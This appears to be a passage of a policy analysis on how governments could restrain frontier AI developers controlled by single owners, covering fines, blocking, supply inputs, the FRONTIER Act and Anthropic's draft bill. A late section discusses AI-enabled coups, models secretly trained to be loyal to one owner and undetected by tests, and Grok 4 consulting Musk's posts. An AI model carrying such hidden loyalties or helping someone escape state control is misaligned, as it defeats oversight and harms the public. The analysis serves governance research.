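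| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors; it held about 26% of the equity in October 2025 | The company's board, or the Foundation by changing the board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust with no claim on profits can elect most of the seven directors | The board |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang: about 84% in company records from early 2025 | Nobody inside the company |

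Three of the six, SpaceX, Meta and DeepSeek, therefore have a controlling owner in the full sense. Musk's position is the strongest on paper. Before SpaceX's share sale, he held 93.6% of the ten-vote shares and 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX also told investors in its *S-1/A* that it would rely on Nasdaq's exemptions for "controlled companies", which need not have a majority of independent directors.

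At Google, neither founder can overrule the board without the other. That is a weak check if they usually agree, but a government would at least have two people it could try to persuade.

Delaware and California helped shape how OpenAI is governed. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated mission against profit. The two states' attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. In return, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission. These safeguards are weaker because most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

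Formal power to remove a chief executive may also be of little use if the staff side with him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Anthropic's trust chooses its own members. Anthropic announced that the latest is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 and reportedly planned to give Amodei and the other founders extra votes. Under the rules it described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the founders' extra votes could eventually affect those powers.

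### What each group of levers could do

#### Fines

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add daily fines.

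SpaceX took in $18.67 billion in 2025, or about $51 million a day. Against that income, the maximum fines look like this:

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Equivalent for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 28 minutes of revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 hour 24 minutes of revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | About $560 million, or 11 days of revenue |
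| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | 2% of revenue while the breach lasts |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 20% of revenue while the breach lasts |

Several violations at once would multiply these sums. Even so, Musk's 42% share of a $10 million daily fine would be $4.2 million, or about $1.5 billion if he defied an order for a year, roughly 0.2% of his wealth at the start of 2026. The state fines are small enough that a company could treat them as a business expense.

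Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes stiffer penalties, which would be tied to global revenue and rise for repeat violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. These penalties would grow with the company, but they would still take months to impose and collect, and an owner who believes his next model will be worth trillions might willingly pay them.

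#### Blocking

Blocking worked on X in Brazil because X needed Brazilian users. If an AI developer uses a model only inside the company, for research, writing software or designing the next model, a state has no public service to block. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts models used only internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover them by requiring the largest developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months.

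Blocking also does not work against model weights that a developer has already published. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Italy ordered DeepSeek's app blocked in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights and run them on rented chips. An order to DeepSeek could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

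A frontier model's unpublished weights fit on a single drive. An owner who expected his home state to act against him could send a copy abroad in minutes, but he would still need a large data centre there to run the model for many users.

#### People

Most of the people who run the six developers live in the United States, while Liang and his engineers live in China. Their home states can question, charge or arrest them. Host states can do much less, as France found when Musk ignored its summons. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

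The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to wilfully violate an emergency order or direct someone else to violate one. This is the part of the bill most likely to worry a controlling owner, because it applies to the person who gave the instruction, and prosecutors would not have to prove which subsidiary did what.

Staff may matter more than the owner, because a frontier model needs engineers to train it, maintain it and keep the data centre running, and they can resign or refuse to work. Staff loyalty brought Altman back to OpenAI, but staff could also shut a project down if they thought their employer was acting dangerously. The threat of prison might make them more determined to stop, or more loyal to an owner who promises to pay for their lawyers. Staff will lose some of this power as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

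#### Affiliates

Brazil had to argue that X and Starlink formed one group before it could make Starlink pay X's fines. SpaceX has since bought both X and xAI, so a host state can now use Starlink's licences to put pressure on xAI with less need for that argument. But the merger makes it harder for Washington to put pressure on xAI, because the US government depends on SpaceX for crew flights and military communications.

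The FRONTIER Act would bind a developer's affiliates, their successors and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Its definition of "affiliate" looks badly drafted. It describes companies linked "through an intermediary" but omits the usual words about direct control, so a lawyer could argue that it does not include a company's immediate parent. The clause about acting in concert would probably cover the parent anyway.

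The controlling owners of Meta and Google have less to protect outside the company in dispute, because most of their wealth is in its shares. Any large host state can, however, threaten the two companies' advertising income. Liang also founded the investment fund High-Flyer, which is as much within Beijing's reach as DeepSeek.

#### Ownership

Beijing could probably let Liang keep his profits but take away his control, as regulators did with Jack Ma at Ant. Washington has no comparable routine power over an American owner. The law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business concerned foreign adversaries. Congress could write a law for domestic owners, but one aimed at a named person would face a challenge under the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial. An owner could also demand compensation for losing his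 voting rights.

Antitrust courts can order a company to sell a business, as they did with Standard Oil in 1911. Such cases take years, and judges would need to find harm to competition, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Whether a disclosure law identifies a controlling owner can depend on how it measures ownership. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to name owners with at least a 5% interest if the company is private, but only those with at least 50% if it is listed. If "interest" means equity, SpaceX would not have to name Musk and Meta would not have to name Zuckerberg. Both men are already publicly known, but the rule would then miss two of the three controlling owners, which suggests it was not written to address this problem.

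#### Inputs

An AI developer depends on physical supplies far more than a messaging app does, and a handful of states control them.

| Input | Who can withhold it | How soon the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | The United States, home of Nvidia, and also Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make the chips, the machines that print them and their memory | Months, because installed chips keep working |
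| Data centres | The national, state or local government where the building stands | Months for a new site, hours if officials close an existing one |
| Electricity | The local utility and its regulators | Hours, unless the site generates its own |
| Rented computing | The cloud company, and through it that company's home state, usually the United States | Hours |
| Capital | Investors, banks and stock-market regulators | Months or years |

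The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so it has already used much of its power to cut off DeepSeek's access to inputs such as chips. It could cut off far more from its own developers. A host state such as Brazil controls hardly any of these inputs unless it has data centres on its territory.

Anthropic rents much of its computing, including from SpaceX under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A government that wanted to stop Anthropic could put pressure on the companies that supply it. SpaceX owns xAI, which generates power with its own turbines, so to stop xAI the government would have to deal with Musk at every step or send officers to the site. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX may also give Musk leverage over a competitor, which no government chose to give him.

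Turning off a data centre is probably the strongest physical measure on the list, but it is crude because the same buildings may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces.

### Stopping a model within hours

The earlier confrontations lasted from weeks to years, and states could usually wait that long. The harm from X's defiance of Brazil grew slowly and largely stopped once X gave way. An AI model could break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon in far less time than a court needs to schedule a hearing. If the model or its owner copies the weights elsewhere, a later court victory may achieve nothing.

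#### The export letter of June 2026

The United States has already halted a frontier model in a day. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and access to them by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

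Anthropic disabled both models late the same Friday, Fortune (2026) reported. American users lost access too, although the letter did not cover them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they could check users' nationality. This suggests that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were American. Commerce later allowed release to some trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

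The order took effect quickly because Anthropic cooperated, since no official switched anything off. An owner who ignored it would risk prosecution and, for a wilful breach, up to 20 years in prison, but his model would keep running in the meantime. Export law is also a narrow legal basis because it concerns foreigners. A developer that could verify citizenship might go on using a dangerous model with an all-American staff. The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so it was hard for anyone else to judge whether it was justified.

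Other existing powers fit less well. The Defense Production Act is better at making a company supply something than at making it stop doing something. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from its market, but it can't order the developer to stop using the model in California. China's regulators took Didi out of app stores within days and could surely shut down DeepSeek's service as quickly.

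#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

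The procedure runs in steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It binds the developer as soon as officials serve it. If the danger is too close, the secretary can skip the warning and the chance to fix the problem first.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing on the day it receives the order, the limit is 37 days: 30 for the ruling and seven more.
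4. Before then, the secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings.

Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order followed. The order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, which would stop a developer from making a small change and starting again.

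This would deal with a defiant owner much better than anything now in force. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the government could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposes starting at a tenth of that figure and warns that dangerous models may need less computing over time. The EU can bring smaller models under its rules individually, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

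The second gap is that the bill would bar the president and all agencies from limiting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. That would protect developers from improvised orders like the June letter, but it would also prevent the government from quickly issuing such an order if the new procedure failed.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill, which it considered the only one with a chance of passing before then.

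#### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with safeguards against overreach. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model running. Evaluators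 could also certify themselves. The draft would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so states could lose a remedy they have today.

| | Export letter, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | A federal court, at the department's request |
| Grounds | National security and foreign access | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
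| When a court can step in | After the letter | Usually only after a final order, up to 45 days later | Before any block |
| Position in late 2026 | Ended on 30 June | In committee | Anthropic promised revisions |

The draft's threshold comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). American judges can issue emergency orders within a day, so going through a court would not always be slow. But the department would first have to prepare a detailed technical case, possibly about a model that only the developer understands.

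*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said the draft put some of the company's ideas into legal language for a few offices and did not include everything it wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft. Hashim thought the draft came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. After the supply-chain label and the June letter, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but it wrote the protection so strongly that it would also help a developer whose model really was dangerous.

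#### The NSA's request over cryptography

In December 2026, news reports revealed that the government had also been using requests to restrain AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), one worry was that China might steal the results, and it was unclear whether all three companies had complied.

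Reuters' sources said more definitely that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for AI code-breaking research and give the agency the first look at significant findings. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

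OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat and that they were restricting customers' ability to look for such weaknesses. They did not announce a pause. Altman told a podcast that it was up to the government to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

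A quiet request can work faster than any statute, and it cost the government nothing. VandeHei said that officials more widely review unreleased models and have rejected or pulled back several, a practice he compared to a secret regulatory regime. ArcaMax reported that President Trump had signed an order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews. The weakness of these arrangements is that they depend on the developers' goodwill. The reports mentioned no request to SpaceX or Meta, so they don't show how a controlling owner would have answered. Musk might have agreed, as xAI did to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms. If he had refused, the NSA would have had no published power to make him stop.

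### Could one person escape outside control?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. That person might be a head of government, a general or the head of an AI company. It would also be bad if a controlling owner became too powerful for any state to stop, even if he never tried to take one over. Both scenarios depend on several assumptions.

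Defying or overthrowing a state takes many people, and they can refuse to help. For example, the coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

AI would then have to replace those people. Software engineers, analysts and hackers are the most likely to go first, since they work on computers. Soldiers and police would take much longer to replace, because someone has to build the robots. So an owner could probably do without most of his staff well before he could field an army, and the less dramatic version of the argument requires only that AI replace the staff.

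The AI must also obey the owner and nobody else. Davidson and colleagues described two ways this could happen. He might keep the best models to himself, or his engineers might train them to be secretly loyal to him in a way that testing would miss. Such loyalty could also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said this was unintended and changed the model's instructions. A deliberate secret loyalty would be far more serious. The engineers who built it could report it, but it is uncertain whether auditors could find one that nobody reported.

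One developer must also be far enough ahead that the rest of the world can't respond with similar AI. This seems the weakest part of the argument in late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic independently reached their findings about encryption at about the same time. A developer only months ahead would face governments with access to nearly equal models. That could change quickly if one company automated its research before the others. Davidson and colleagues thought that AI able to do AI research might turn a lead of months into a huge gap in ability.

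Finally, governments would have to notice too late or act too slowly. The NSA learned of the encryption work months before the public did, but from the developers themselves. An owner who planned to defy the state would have no reason to tell it, and officials have few ways to find out for themselves until a law like the FRONTIER Act covers internal use.

If each of these five steps had an even chance and they were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of about 3%. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because rapid progress in AI would make several steps more likely at once by making staff easier to replace, widening the leader's advantage and leaving governments further behind. Nobody has a sound method for estimating it, but even a few per cent would justify some preparation, because such an outcome would be hard to reverse.

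### The danger of strong state powers

A government that can stop any AI developer at will might use that power against its critics. Judge Lin found that American officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the Justice Department went to court on the side of xAI and X. With that power, the same administration could stop one developer and leave another running.

Halting developers would also concentrate power. Suppose three developers have roughly equal models and a president halts two of them on doubtful grounds. The third then owes its lead to him. Davidson and colleagues treated heads of government as at least as worrying as company bosses, because heads of government already command soldiers and officials whom AI could replace.

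The FRONTIER Act has some safeguards against misuse of the secretary's orders. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, publish final orders and give reasons, and could not reissue a provisional order on the same facts. But a provisional order could silence a developer for up to 45 days with almost no judicial review, which is long enough to ruin a product launch or to cover the weeks before an election. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little to stop a president from misusing AI himself.

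Still, the power to halt a model is less dangerous than the power to take it over. If a government turns a model off, nobody has it, at least for a while. If it forces the developer to hand the model over, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude, the government gains whatever the owner loses. A reasonable compromise might be to make halting a model easy for a few days and difficult after that, with a judge reviewing the order within the first week, and to make forcing a handover much harder. Critics of Anthropic's draft would probably object that even a few days' review pressures officials to hold back, but a judge who hears the case while the model is already off has less reason to fear a mistake.

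### Proposed remedies

#### Licensing

Today a developer can train a model and wait for the state to object. Licensing would make it an offence to train or run a powerful model without permission, so officials would not need to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. This would help most against an owner who keeps his best model inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act would license independent evaluators rather than developers. A large developer would only have to file a statement about its owners and offices and pay a fee. The fine for not doing so would be $10,000 a day, which is 0.02% of SpaceX's daily revenue. Licensing developers would give officials more control and more opportunity for favouritism. It would also suit established companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily than newcomers.

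#### Fitness tests for owners

Bank supervisors already assess the owners of banks. In the EU, anyone who wants a tenth or more of a bank's votes needs approval from supervisors, who consider the buyer's reputation. They can also have a shareholder's votes suspended if the shareholder's influence harms the bank's sound management.

A similar test for AI developers would address one-person control more directly than any other remedy, because it could take away the owner's power to make decisions without taking his money. But while a regulator can measure a bank's capital, there is no agreed measure of whether a person should command a very capable AI, so a hostile government could fail an owner for his politics. The test would also come too late for Musk and Zuckerberg unless it covered existing owners, and they would certainly fight that in court.

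#### Independent directors

A director whom the owner can dismiss is a poor check on him, so this remedy works only if someone else chooses the director. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are both attempts to arrange this. Neither is publicly known to have stopped a release over the chief executive's objection, so they are largely untested.

A government could license a developer only if it had such a board, with its own staff and the right to halt a model. The directors would learn of trouble sooner than a regulator, and they would not answer to the president. But OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that the directors would also need the support of the company's engineers.

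#### Whistleblower protection

California's law protects employees of frontier developers who report serious risks. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included federal protections too, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but the bill as introduced has no section on them.

Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of the remedies and the hardest to abuse. It can't force an owner to do anything, but it can help officials learn about an internal model, or a model's hidden loyalty, that no outside test would find. It becomes less useful as AI replaces the people who might have spoken up, which is a reason to have it in place early.

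#### Agreed shutdown powers

A developer could agree in advance to let someone else turn off its models. OpenAI's undertakings come closest to this. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and the attorneys general can go to court if the company ignores the committee. The attorneys general obtained these undertakings because OpenAI had been a charity. SpaceX and Meta have never been charities, so they have no such obligation.

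Starlink's history in Ukraine shows the risk of relying on agreements of this kind. The Pentagon was already buying the service under contract when SpaceX restricted Ukrainian military terminals in October 2026. Accounts differ on whether the White House ordered the limit, but SpaceX could impose it without warning because it ran the network. A state that wants the power to shut down an AI developer's systems therefore needs a physical means of doing so that the owner does not control. This could be a power switch at the data centre, a cloud company with standing instructions, or, as some researchers have proposed, chips that stop working without a regularly renewed code. Splitting control between a state official and an independent body, so that both must agree to a shutdown, would make the power harder for a president to abuse.

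Chips that need a renewed code to keep running would also help if an owner copied his model's weights and took them abroad, because he would still need chips he could use there. The United States could require Nvidia to build chips this way, but China would presumably make its own without the feature. Most chips already in data centres would also lack it, so for several years an owner who had bought enough of them could still run his models without permission.
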